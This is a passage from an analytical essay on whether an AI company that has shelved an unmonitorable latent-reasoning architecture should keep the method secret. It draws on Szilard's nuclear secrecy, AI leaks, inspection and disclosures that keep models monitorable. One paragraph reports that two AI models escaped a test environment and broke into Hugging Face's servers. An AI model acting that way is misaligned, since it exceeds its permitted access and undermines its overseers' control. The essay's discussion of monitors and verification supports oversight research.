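This argument assumes that the leader would use its lead to be careful. If it would instead use the time to make its AI more powerful, a closer race sacrifices less safety. Bostrom also saw benefits in openness. Openness would make it harder for a small group to monopolise advanced AI, and outside researchers might care more about safety than the developers do. He thought openness about safety methods was clearly good as long as it didn't reveal too much else, and openness about goals and governance was generally welcome. He had mixed views on openness about capabilities.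 He was most worried about sharing science and source code, especially near the end of the race, since anything published much earlier would probably have spread by then anyway. On this view, a company that has shelved latent reasoning should share its monitoring tools and its policy of refusal, be careful about sharing its results, and keep the method secret.

Publishing the method could also change how rivals behave once they catch up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of risky technology races between states, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that a trailing state that is only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. If companies behave similarly, helping a cautious rival catch up may remove its reason for waiting.

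### Mythos Preview and Model 2

In April 2026, Anthropic described a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, in its *System Card* (2026) but did not release the model to the public. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), it was the first language model that could automatically find severe software flaws in large numbers. Anthropic first gave access to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

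In late May, Anthropic said that models of this class needed stronger cyber safeguards before general release, and that it expected to offer the models to all customers within weeks (The Next Web, *Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4.8 is its most honest AI model yet*, 2026). The public later got Fable 5. Anthropic kept the capability, but it chose its first users well and tied general access to a safeguard. Every rival could learn from the system card that such a model was possible. Revealing this was easier to justify than announcing a success with latent reasoning, because defenders could use the time before general release to patch software.

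A company with a shelved architecture could copy part of this approach by letting monitoring researchers run the model on the company's computers and study its internal vectors, without giving them the weights or the training recipe. The researchers would learn that the technique works, so the company would need to trust them to keep that secret.

Anthropic announced that Model 2 worked, but not how. On 14 August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed the internal model, which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Axios reported that staff used it "heavily" for coding, generating data and running agents, and that Anthropic had no plans to release it. Anthropic was therefore withholding Model 2 as a product while using its capability in full.

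The company revealed a lot about how well Model 2 performed. 吕 (2026), in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, reports that Model 2 solved 62.8% of 449 real research problems from inside the company, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. On a more general index it was only about 1.5 points ahead, with a wide margin of error. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, equates this lead to about a month of progress, though he suspects that the index understates the model. If the race is as decisive as Armstrong and colleagues assumed, a small lead is the most dangerous kind to reveal, but rivals learned little that would help them build Model 2.

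Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. Outsiders quickly offered other explanations. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an automatically generated summary, attributed the decision not to release the model to fears about misalignment and cybersecurity. Mowshowitz thought the model might be too specialised to sell, too dangerous, or likely to speed up competitors. 吕 read the disclosure as a signal to investors, shortly before Anthropic's share sale, that the company was still at the frontier. 新智元's *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026) noted that Anthropic had also said it would not release Mythos, and suggested that the same cycle was starting again.

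Even so, the disclosure gave outsiders something to examine. Mowshowitz had doubted the value of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic told the public about alarming incidents it could have kept secret. A company that announces a real refusal should say plainly whether it is still using the technique, so that readers don't mistake an unreleased product for an abandoned capability, or the reverse.

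### A decision with three rivals

Suppose the company that shelved the latent-reasoning architecture has three rivals and wants to minimise the chance that any of them uses the technique within two years. For each option, it estimates j, the probability that a rival joins the refusal and keeps its word, and u, the probability that a rival uses the technique if it doesn't do both. Each rival then uses the technique with probability (1 − j) × u. If the rivals decide independently, the chance that at least one uses it is 1 − (1 − (1 − j) × u)³.

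The values below are invented. In the first case, the technique is rare and the rivals are unlikely to cooperate. In the second, the technique is fairly obvious and the rivals would gladly avoid it if others did too.

| Option | Rare technique: j, u | At least one rival uses it | Obvious technique: j, u | At least one rival uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0%, 10% | 27% | 0%, 60% | 94% |
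| Mutual promise with rivals | 30%, 30% | 51% | 80%, 70% | 36% |
| General refusal, no results | 10%, 15% | 35% | 50%, 65% | 69% |
| Announcing that it works | 10%, 40% | 74% | 50%, 75% | 76% |
| Full publication | 10%, 80% | 98% | 50%, 90% | 83% |

Telling a discreet evaluator would barely change these figures, so the company can do so alongside any of the options. Publishing after more than two years counts as silence here.

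Silence is best for the rare technique. For the obvious one, the mutual promise is best, or a general refusal if lawyers rule out a promise between competitors. Announcing success is worse than a general refusal in both cases because, under the assumed values, it encourages copying without persuading more rivals to join. A company that thinks proof would win over many more rivals should raise j for that option and recalculate.

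Whether a general refusal is better than silence depends on how likely rivals are to use the technique anyway. A refusal is better if j is greater than 1 − (u under silence / u after the refusal). For the rare technique, the announcement raises u from 10% to 15%, so each rival needs more than a 33% chance of joining. For the obvious one, the same five-point increase raises u from 60% to 65%, so an 8% chance is enough.

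The company may not know which case it is in. With these values, silence is better than a general refusal only if the company is at least about 75% sure that the technique is rare. Companies often have reason to doubt that a technique is rare, especially when it would let models reason with less compute.

In practice, the rivals' decisions are unlikely to be independent, because a rival may join only if everyone else does. If one refusal releases all the others from the mutual promise, the chance of use in the obvious case rises from 36% to about 47%. The mutual promise is still better than any other option in the table, but its success depends heavily on the least willing rival.

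The company can also learn more before it reveals anything important. It could first ask an evaluator to check its evidence, then ask each rival privately whether it would accept a general rule against unmonitorable models. Their answers would improve its estimate of j. If they refuse, the company can still keep its results secret, which it couldn't do after announcing that the technique works.

### When the secrecy should end

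While the company still remembers the reasons for its decision, it should write down the conditions under which it would change its mind. For each condition, it should specify which layers of information it would release, because a development that makes a warning urgent may not justify publishing the method.

| What changes | What the company should release |
|---|---|
| Another group publishes the technique | Its monitoring tools and evidence of danger at once; the method only if defenders need details that the other group left out |
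| A monitor can follow latent reasoning reliably | The monitor first, and the method once other developers have had time to adopt it |
| Outside specialists show that the danger was a mistake | All its results, including the faulty test |
| An enforced law or agreement bars unmonitorable models | Enough of its results to help inspectors recognise such models, but not the method |
| A rival seems about to use the technique unaware of the danger | A private warning to the rival and a regulator, then a public one if the rival goes ahead |

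A condition such as "when monitoring improves" is too vague, since people could later disagree about whether it has been met. The company could require a monitor to catch 95% of planned sabotage in a set of hidden tests while flagging no more than 1% of harmless cases. It could also require two outside teams to get that result on the shelved model itself, since a monitor that works on small public models might fail on a much stronger one. These numbers are examples, but the company should choose its own before it sees the results.

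The conditions may never be met, so the decision also needs a review date. A software flaw becomes public by default when the deadline passes, but a dangerous training method should stay secret by default, provided that named people have reexamined the evidence and given new reasons in writing. The company should publish a warning about the danger unless someone can explain by the review date why the public shouldn't hear about it.

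The company also has to plan for a change of owner. A buyer may see the shelved method as a valuable asset and not care why it was shelved. The company can write the refusal and its conditions into the terms of a sale, or give an outside body a veto over any later use. It should do this early, because a company short of money will find it much harder to turn down a buyer who wants the method.

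## Keeping the secret and noticing when it has failed

A company can plan when to end its secrecy, but someone else may end it first. Between 1934 and 1940, the physicist Leo Szilard tried repeatedly to keep knowledge of the nuclear chain reaction from Nazi Germany. He partly succeeded, though historians still disagree about how much his successes mattered.

### A secret patent

Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled Germany for England, thought of the chain reaction in 1933. If a neutron (a particle from an atom's nucleus) could strike a nucleus and release two more neutrons, each of those could do the same, and the energy released would grow very quickly. He didn't know of any element that behaved this way, but he patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret.

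Szilard's purpose in taking out the patent is disputed. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, describes a patent as the only means a scientist then had of controlling how others used his work. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Katja Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that Szilard wanted to get the British authorities interested enough to pay for research. In her case study of Szilard for MIRI, whose conclusions are listed in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Grace leaves his purpose open but finds that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention.

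In 1935 Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. He predicted that many people would think this premature "until it will be too late to take any action". Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind. They also suspected him of wanting to make money.

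According to Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, only one other person, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau, thought of a chain reaction in those years. Then, in December 1938, Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium by neutrons. Within about a week of the news spreading, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer independently saw that a chain reaction might be possible. A company that thinks its insight is rare should watch for discoveries like this, which can suddenly make it obvious to others.

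### Joliot-Curie refuses

In January 1939 Szilard asked Fermi to keep quiet about fission. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" He put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10% and called that remote. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% isn't remote if people may die of it.

Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie in Paris on 2 February. He explained the danger and said he might send a cable later if physicists in America agreed to secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie about fission, but didn't mention secrecy. When no cable came for weeks, the French team assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they published their discovery that fission releases neutrons.

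The physicists at Columbia University had found the same thing and had just sent their own papers to a journal. Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded Fermi to hold them back. When the French result appeared, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction can sustain itself.

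On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a more detailed plan. Authors would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr doubted that the plan would work but went along with it, and a group in Washington doing similar research also agreed.

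According to Weart, Joliot-Curie refused for several reasons. He disliked secrecy on principle. His team doubted that everyone would keep to a pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. If somebody else published first, the team might struggle to raise money for nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They also thought the secret was already out, because an American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington group had made the same discovery. That group had seen a different kind of neutron, which couldn't sustain a chain reaction. Szilard cabled to explain this, but the French still decided to publish.

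Columbia gave up the plan after a similar misunderstanding. Rabi learned that a physicist in Illinois knew about the group's results and concluded that they had already spread. Szilard later recalled that he himself had told the physicist, under a promise of secrecy. Both laboratories therefore abandoned the plan partly because of leaks that had not happened. A company could check a reported leak quickly if it kept an up-to-date list of who knows the secret, like the access documents Conjecture designed.

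On 22 April the French published their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries. Weart thinks the secrecy plan came "within an inch of success", but Ord thinks the chain reaction was very easy to discover once fission was known.

These judgements concern different facts. Many physicists could guess that a chain reaction was possible, but measuring how many neutrons each fission released was hard, and Weart says that only the Paris and Columbia groups were then doing that kind of experiment. The Paris group believed that scientists everywhere were competing with them, much as the structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey overestimated their risk of being scooped. If the two groups had agreed to keep their results secret, they could probably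 have delayed others from learning the number by months, but not from thinking of the general idea.

### What the physicists withheld in 1940

After war broke out, Szilard had more success. In February 1940 he wrote a paper on how to build a nuclear reactor and asked the journal not to print it. He also used the paper to pressure the government, which had done little about fission. In a letter that reached President Roosevelt, Albert Einstein warned that the paper would be published unless someone delayed it. But the government left censorship to the scientists.

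That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them, and their result suggested that graphite, a form of carbon, would work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the head of his department, eventually asked him to keep the figure secret, and he did.

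For decades, Fermi's unpublished graphite figure looked like the secret that mattered most. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. German scientists then relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart suggested that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war, and Ord also blames a mistaken measurement.

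Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this account. They simulated Bothe's experiment with modern data and concluded that his graphite was impractical for a reactor because it contained too much boron, a strong neutron absorber. The American project succeeded because physicists found unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania, from which manufacturers could make better graphite. Germany had lost its supply of American petroleum coke in January 1940 and was desperately short of coke for making steel. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew that boron had contaminated the sample, but it considered purer graphite practically impossible to produce.

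Fermi's secret figure was also less new than it seemed. It matched a prediction Werner Heisenberg had made in Germany in 1939, and Park and colleagues think Fermi got it "almost certainly by mistake", since the true value is somewhat higher. Publishing it would have given the Germans a reason to suspect impurities in Bothe's graphite, but another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron within months. If this account is right, keeping the figure secret achieved little, because Germany already had the idea but lacked the material.

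Another case shows that secrecy can delay some rivals much longer than others. In May 1940 Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, worked out that a reactor would produce a new element that should undergo fission. This was plutonium, which the United States later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Turner held back his paper at Szilard's urging. According to Ord, German physicists had the same idea in July 1940 and the British had it in early 1941, but the Soviets learned of it only in 1943, from spies. Silence therefore gained about two months against Germany and almost three years against the Soviet Union.

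On 15 June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium, because they hadn't noticed its connection with fission. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist who had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, was already asking journal editors to send all papers on fission to a committee, which would circulate sensitive ones to a few researchers. He expected these papers to be published eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit. Within weeks he had secured the restrictions on publication that Szilard had wanted for years, helped by his official position and the German invasion of France.

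According to MIRI, Grace concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may not have made much difference because Germany was far behind for other reasons.

### Flerov notices the silence

Breit's censorship covered one subject, so readers who followed it could see the gap. In April 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov wrote to Stalin that recent journals from the United States, Britain and Germany contained nothing about fission. Flerov correctly inferred that scientists there were working on it in secret, and he urged Stalin to act (Pais, 1990, *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*).

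It isn't clear how much the letter achieved. Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet bomb, believed it may have played some role, while The New York Review of Books doubts whether it would have been enough by itself. The letter wasn't the first such appeal. In February 1941, Maslov (1941) had written to the defence commissar to argue for military work on atomic energy, citing research mostly published abroad.

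Spies had also brought better evidence. In *David Holloway's Interview*, from the Nuclear Museum, the historian says that a British report explaining why a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941. Nobody acted on it, partly because the German army was approaching the city and partly because Lavrenti Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942 and turned it into a crash programme only after Hiroshima. A rival can have the right information for years without trusting it enough to spend much on it.

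### How secrets get out of AI companies

Joliot-Curie could defeat the physicists' plan alone, and a single company could likewise break a promise between AI companies. Developers widely shared a hope that they would keep reasoning readable, but they had made no binding promise to do so. After reports about Astra's design, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler wrote that, if the reports were true, the company seemed to be breaking one of the industry's few red lines.

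Staff can also talk. A single anonymous source revealed Astra's architecture, and Mills's account of the debates over unreleased models came from insiders. Others change jobs, and many leading American AI companies are based in California, where courts generally won't enforce an agreement that stops employees from joining a competitor. Even an engineer who takes no files will remember which experiments worked.

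Spies can get the details that a rumour leaves out. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviets very detailed information on the plutonium bomb. Ord estimates that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak between two months and two years after a breakthrough. That is a leak rate of between 6 and 0.5 a year in the formula for how much delay secrecy adds. He admits that the Soviets may have been unusually good at spying, since many of their agents believed in communism, but he guesses that defending against spies will remain very difficult.

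AI companies have had information stolen too. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details from employees' discussions of its technology. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems.

Rivals can also learn from a product without stealing anything. American officials and companies have accused Chinese developers of distilling American models, including their reasoning steps. A shelved technique has no product to copy, but related publications can still reveal it. In 1939 the physicist Rudolf Peierls published a method for calculating how much material a chain reaction needs, after wondering whether he should. The following year he and Otto Frisch calculated that a bomb needed kilograms of uranium rather than tons, and they kept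 that result secret. According to the Nuclear Museum's interview with Holloway, two Soviet physicists used Peierls's published method to calculate a figure of 10 kilograms. A company that publishes tools for monitoring latent reasoning should check what they reveal about the model it built them for.

Silence is the hardest of these signals to avoid. A company that stops publishing on one topic gives rivals the same clue Flerov had. Ord doubts that the United States could realistically have hidden the gap in its journals. An AI company can do somewhat better by restricting a whole class of research before it has anything to hide, so that no single topic disappears. But this also keeps more harmless work from other researchers.

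### What leaked about Astra

On 1 September 2026 the technology publication The Information, citing an anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development, reported that OpenAI had built Astra with a technique called recurrent depth. With recurrent depth, a model runs some of its layers several times for each token instead of once, so it can do more reasoning before it outputs any text.

*What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who said that, if true, this might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Several experts interviewed for *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026) were less worried about Astra than about the precedent, because they thought other companies would copy the technique and take it further.

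OpenAI had used recurrent depth rather than given it up, and the technique was not new. In 2018, Google researchers had published the Universal Transformer, which reuses a layer in this way. About two months before the Astra report, Raschka had described an open-weight model, Nanbeige 4.2, that runs its 22 layers twice, as if it had 44. He called the technique "a tiny architectural tweak" and pointed out that a larger ordinary model would also do more of its work before writing a word.

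The leak mainly confirmed that a leading company thought the idea worth using at full scale, which can strongly influence where a rival spends its computing power. Suppose a rival thinks a technique has a 20% chance of working at scale, that a serious attempt would cost $100 million, and that success would be worth $300 million. The attempt is worth $60 million on average, less than it would cost, so the rival doesn't make it. If the leak raises the chance to 70%, the attempt is worth $210 million, and the rival goes ahead without learning anything about the method.

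Ord makes the same point about the atomic bomb. Governments hesitated because they might spend a fortune and get nothing, so one of the most important secrets was that a bomb was feasible. The effect was probably smaller for Astra, because Nanbeige had already shown that looping works in a small model.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded with one figure, saying that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". GPT-4, released in 2023, could do little in a single step, so a model at most twice as deep must still write down much of its reasoning. Pachocki did not deny that Astra used recurrence, and he promised more details later. When Hashim asked for more information, OpenAI referred him to Pachocki's post.

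The figure was well chosen, because it addressed the main fear without revealing how the model worked. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's design, so rivals couldn't easily convert the ratio into a number of layers, and outsiders couldn't check it. Hashim presents the figure as evidence that people can still monitor Astra. It may also have helped to prevent a race, since rivals who had imagined a switch to full neuralese learned that OpenAI had made a much smaller change. But they also learned that a small change was useful enough to put in a flagship model.

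The figure did not satisfy some researchers, who thought that no company should weaken monitoring for the sake of performance, even slightly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

### Responding to a leak

When a secret seems to have leaked, the company should first find out which layers of information are public, whether the account is accurate and who believes it. The physicists of 1939 gave up too early because they skipped this step. Rivals may also overlook published information. Ord notes that Soviet physicists published graphite's properties as a moderator in a leading American journal in 1940, but the countries that could have used the result don't seem to have noticed.

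Suppose a newspaper reports that a company has improved its model's performance with latent reasoning, that the method relies on a certain training trick, and that customers are already using the model. In fact, the company used a different trick and has shelved the project. The company should correct the claim about customers, because people who monitor its products need to know whether they can still read the reasoning. It shouldn't correct the claim about the trick, because ruling out a wrong answer helps rivals find the right one.

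An exaggerated claim about the gain is harder to handle. Correcting it with "it was only 30%" confirms that the technique works, but leaving it alone may start a race towards something that doesn't exist, as Khrushchev's boasts about missiles did. If rivals are already reacting, the company could give a limit, as Pachocki did, instead of the exact result. It should also say that it isn't commenting on the other details, so that nobody takes its silence as agreement.

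Whether a company should confirm a true report depends on who still doubts it. If the full method is on the internet, rivals can test it, and refusing to confirm it only confuses everyone else. If only a rumour has leaked, a rival may hesitate for a long time, as Beria did, and an official statement would end that hesitation. The company can respond to a rumour by repeating its general policy on unmonitorable models, and confirm the facts privately to an evaluator or regulator who needs them.

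Trying to take information back can make things worse. In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, a public account of how it had built the bomb. The first version accidentally included a sentence about reactor poisoning, which can stop a reactor from working, and officials removed the sentence from the second version. According to Ord, the Soviets compared the two versions sentence by sentence and learned from the deletion that the problem was important. A company that has published too much should usually leave the document alone, unless hardly anyone has seen it.

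The Smyth Report also served a purpose that a company could copy. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, knew that his scientists would scatter after the war and that some of their knowledge would get out. By publishing much of it, he could make clear what they still had to keep secret. After a leak, a company's employees need to know what they may now discuss. Otherwise the careful ones will say nothing, even to correct dangerous mistakes, and others will guess what is allowed.

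Once every group capable of using the technique has it, continued silence does nothing except hurt defenders. Monitoring researchers are then the main people who still don't know it, and the company should give them whatever they need. If one strong rival has the technique but 20 weaker groups don't, secrecy still delays those groups, so the company should share it with defenders privately. Wellerstein told Grace that Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American wartime research, made a similar argument to President Truman in September 1945. Bush thought the United States couldn't keep scientific secrets from the Soviet Union without also keeping them from most American scientists, and that Soviet spies would probably learn a good deal anyway.

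### The price of tight security

Tight security can prevent people from correcting a mistake. The German army distributed reports on uranium only to those it thought needed them, and Park and colleagues found that Bothe apparently never learned directly that Hanle had found boron in his graphite. With that knowledge and a better value for how carbon scatters neutrons, he could have calculated almost the same absorption figure as the Americans later used. Similarly, if an AI company separates its projects too strictly, one team might shelve a model because no monitor works on it, unaware that another team has built one that does.

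The American project had similar problems. In 1941 the chairman of the government's uranium committee filed away the British report on the bomb without showing it to his scientists. A visiting physicist from the British programme had to tell them about it. A year earlier the same chairman had tried to hold a meeting without Szilard and Fermi because the subject was secret, although it was largely their own research and Szilard had helped to create the secrecy.

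Rules against leaks can also silence the people who understand the danger best. Roosevelt left nuclear policy to a small political committee, and Bush told the atomic scientists not to consider or discuss it. Ord thinks this was a large mistake, because much of the most insightful policy thinking came from the scientists. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned the president not to use the bomb on Japan without first giving it a chance to surrender on clearly stated terms. The petition never reached him, and Groves fired many of its signers. A company that punishes internal criticism as a security problem will hear fewer warnings and give worried employees more reason to go to a journalist.

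A company can reduce these drawbacks by protecting the method much more strictly than the reason for stopping. Only a few engineers need the training recipe, but everyone who designs models should know why the company won't build one it can't monitor. At least one monitoring specialist should have access to the whole project, and the company should be able to give another specialist access quickly when a problem requires it.

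Secrecy is hardest on people at the start of their careers. In April 1940 Szilard persuaded Anderson, a graduate student, to withhold his doctoral thesis when it was already in proof. Szilard recognised the sacrifice and suggested that the government pay young physicists extra for research they couldn't publish. An AI company could do the same, and it could keep a dated record of each person's work so that they receive credit when the secrecy ends. That may be a long way off, though. Wellerstein told Grace that the people who set up nuclear secrecy expected it to be temporary, and that even military planners thought most of it would end shortly after the war.

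## Answering to outsiders while the method stays secret

A company can hide a method from its competitors without hiding it from the people who oversee the company. The case for withholding it rests on the risk that somebody will use it dangerously. That risk justifies keeping a training recipe from a rival, but not stopping an independent expert from checking whether the company has really shelved the technique.

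Anthropic already shows METR the redacted parts of its risk reports, which rivals and the public can't see. METR can then comment publicly on the redactions, as it did in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

### Kokotajlo's case against secret AGI

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads a forecasting group, described the dangers of keeping overseers uninformed in a 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. By AGI (artificial general intelligence) he means a system at least as good as the best human specialists at every cognitive task. He guessed that companies typically announced a new frontier capability three to nine months after they first had it. He expected them to wait longer with AGI, using it in the meantime to build even stronger systems. He thought their leaders would fear a public backlash,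 faster competitors and being shut down by the government.

Under such secrecy, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the AI was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. One of the questions Kokotajlo says they would face is close to the choice about latent reasoning. The company could redesign a system so that people could follow its thoughts, but this would take time and money and make the system less powerful. Its leaders might tell themselves that the existing system was probably not thinking anything bad. He thinks the most likely result is a misaligned system that the people in charge believe is aligned.

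If they did get alignment right, they would hold unprecedented power. They could use the AI to take over the government, or for something less extreme, such as finding out how to avoid a trial for their earlier recklessness.

Kokotajlo used to think openness was bad for humanity, because it would intensify the race and help whoever cut the most corners. He changed his mind because he now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can anyway, and the Chinese government to find out whether or not the American public does. He had also hoped good people would get to AGI first, but he came to think even they would be tempted to abuse it.

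Kokotajlo proposes a compromise that stops short of publishing everything. The public would know what the latest systems can do, and scientists could study them and criticise the company's argument that they are safe, but terrorists still wouldn't get the weights. Companies would publish their best internal test results once their models passed a set level. They would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally, and let employees criticise the safety argument in public without approval. Kokotajlo concedes that bad actors would learn some things sooner, and he is less confident in these proposals than in his account of the danger.

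Most of this argument concerns a system that a company is using. It would apply well to a model like Anthropic's Model 2 if a company used one heavily without telling anyone. A technique gives nobody extra power while it is shelved. But a small group still decides whether the technique is dangerous and whether to resume using it, and Kokotajlo's point about unchecked judgement applies to both decisions.

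His claim that rivals will race regardless is also less convincing when applied to a single technique. Rivals may already be working as fast as they can, but news of a success can change what they work on, as the leak about Astra's design might have done. Kokotajlo also observes that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did, but Beria's distrust of his spies shows that a government can have information without acting on it.

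Giving 10,000 researchers access works for studying what a model does, but not for keeping a method secret. If each person has a 99% chance of keeping a secret, five reviewers will all keep it about 95% of the time, but 10,000 almost certainly won't. A company can open its finished models to many people and show the shelved project to very few.

### A refusal nobody can check

Suppose a company announces that it has given up latent reasoning. Customers can see that its products still write out their reasoning, but nobody outside the company can see what it runs on its research clusters.

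OpenAI gave a similar assurance in July 2026, after two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. One was a research prototype that OpenAI said it had never meant to release. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access" after the incident. These are sensible precautions, but outsiders could not confirm them from the statement, and whoever holds the key can undo the encryption.

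A company's refusal to use a technique reassures outsiders less if the company could reverse it quickly and unnoticed, and a company that shelves a working prototype keeps the progress that makes this possible. Suppose a company starting from nothing would need a year to build a model with latent reasoning, while one with a finished prototype would need two months to get it running again. An inspector who visits every six months would see the new project at least once before it was complete. The company with the prototype could restart it just after one visit and use it for up to four months before the next.

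Deleting the prototype would mean the company needed longer to restart the work, but it would destroy what monitoring researchers need to study. It would be better to encrypt the weights and divide the key between the company and an outside body, so that neither can open the model alone. The engineers would still know how to build another one, so somebody would also have to check what the company trains.

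On 4 June 2026, Anthropic raised the same problem on a larger scale. In *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that AI systems might eventually design their own successors without human help, and that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing development. The company expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

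Favaro and Clark explained why an agreement to pause is harder than nuclear arms control. Developers can hide a training run far more easily than a government can hide a missile silo, and the chips and data centres have many ordinary uses. A company that secretly continued could take the lead from those that stopped. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. One laboratory could pause immediately on its own, but Favaro and Clark thought this would mostly just change which company was in front.

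Verifying that a company has given up a single technique may be harder than verifying a full pause. During a pause, unusually busy data centres would be suspicious. A company that gives up only latent reasoning keeps training other models, so its data centres look equally busy whether or not it is telling the truth, and inspectors would have to know what the chips are doing.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* described the proposal as an "extremely complex process of AI arms control" and named lack of time as one of its main obstacles. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, OpenAI had argued the day before that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, and that no one company should decide the pace of AI. OpenAI's position can be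 reconciled with Anthropic's, since governments could run the inspections that Anthropic wants.

On 28 July employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools for deliberately slowing AI development. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures and noted that both companies had endorsed the text.

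The statement did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of the signers he had talked to wanted a pause to be possible but didn't want one. Signing it was therefore a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a working technique.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both kept it. Inspection can change this by making cheaters likely to lose more than they gain.

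Let G be what a company gains by secretly using a banned technique without being caught, and L what it loses if inspectors catch it, both compared with keeping its promise. If d is the chance of detection, cheating doesn't pay as long as

d × L > (1 − d) × G, or d > G / (G + L).

Suppose, using invented figures, that undetected cheating is worth $4 billion to a company. If getting caught costs $1 billion, inspectors need more than an 80% chance of catching the cheating to deter it. If getting caught costs $6 billion, for example because all the rivals start using the technique too, a chance above 40% is enough. Inspection therefore doesn't need to be perfect when the penalty is large, but outsiders have little reason to trust a company's word when the chance of detection is close to zero.

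### Revealing properties instead of methods

Overseers can often learn what they need without seeing the method. On 9 September 2026 Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter asking OpenAI what it had done to assess whether changes to Astra, including "recurrent depth", would affect oversight of its AI agents. OpenAI could answer without explaining how to build Astra.

The next day the non-profit laboratory Redwood Research published *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), which asks companies to answer such questions regularly by reporting how much reasoning their architectures allow without readable text. It suggests a rough measure called opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of calculation a model can perform without producing any step that people can interpret. A model that runs its whole stack of layers 50 times before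 writing a word has roughly 50 times the opaque serial depth of a model that runs the stack once.

Outside evaluators would check the figures, but they might not need to see the architectures. Redwood suggests the evaluators could interview employees, who would also have a way to tell them confidentially if a report was false. The public would learn the approximate range of depths across the company's models and how the company calculated them.

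The company could state each depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, measured the same way. This would be more informative than Pachocki's comparison of Astra with GPT-4, because anyone can examine an open-weight model.

The reports would cover every general-purpose model inside the company that is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, even if the company never plans to release it. Redwood wants to include research prototypes partly because it is cheaper to abandon an architecture early in development. The plan also asks for two other kinds of disclosure:

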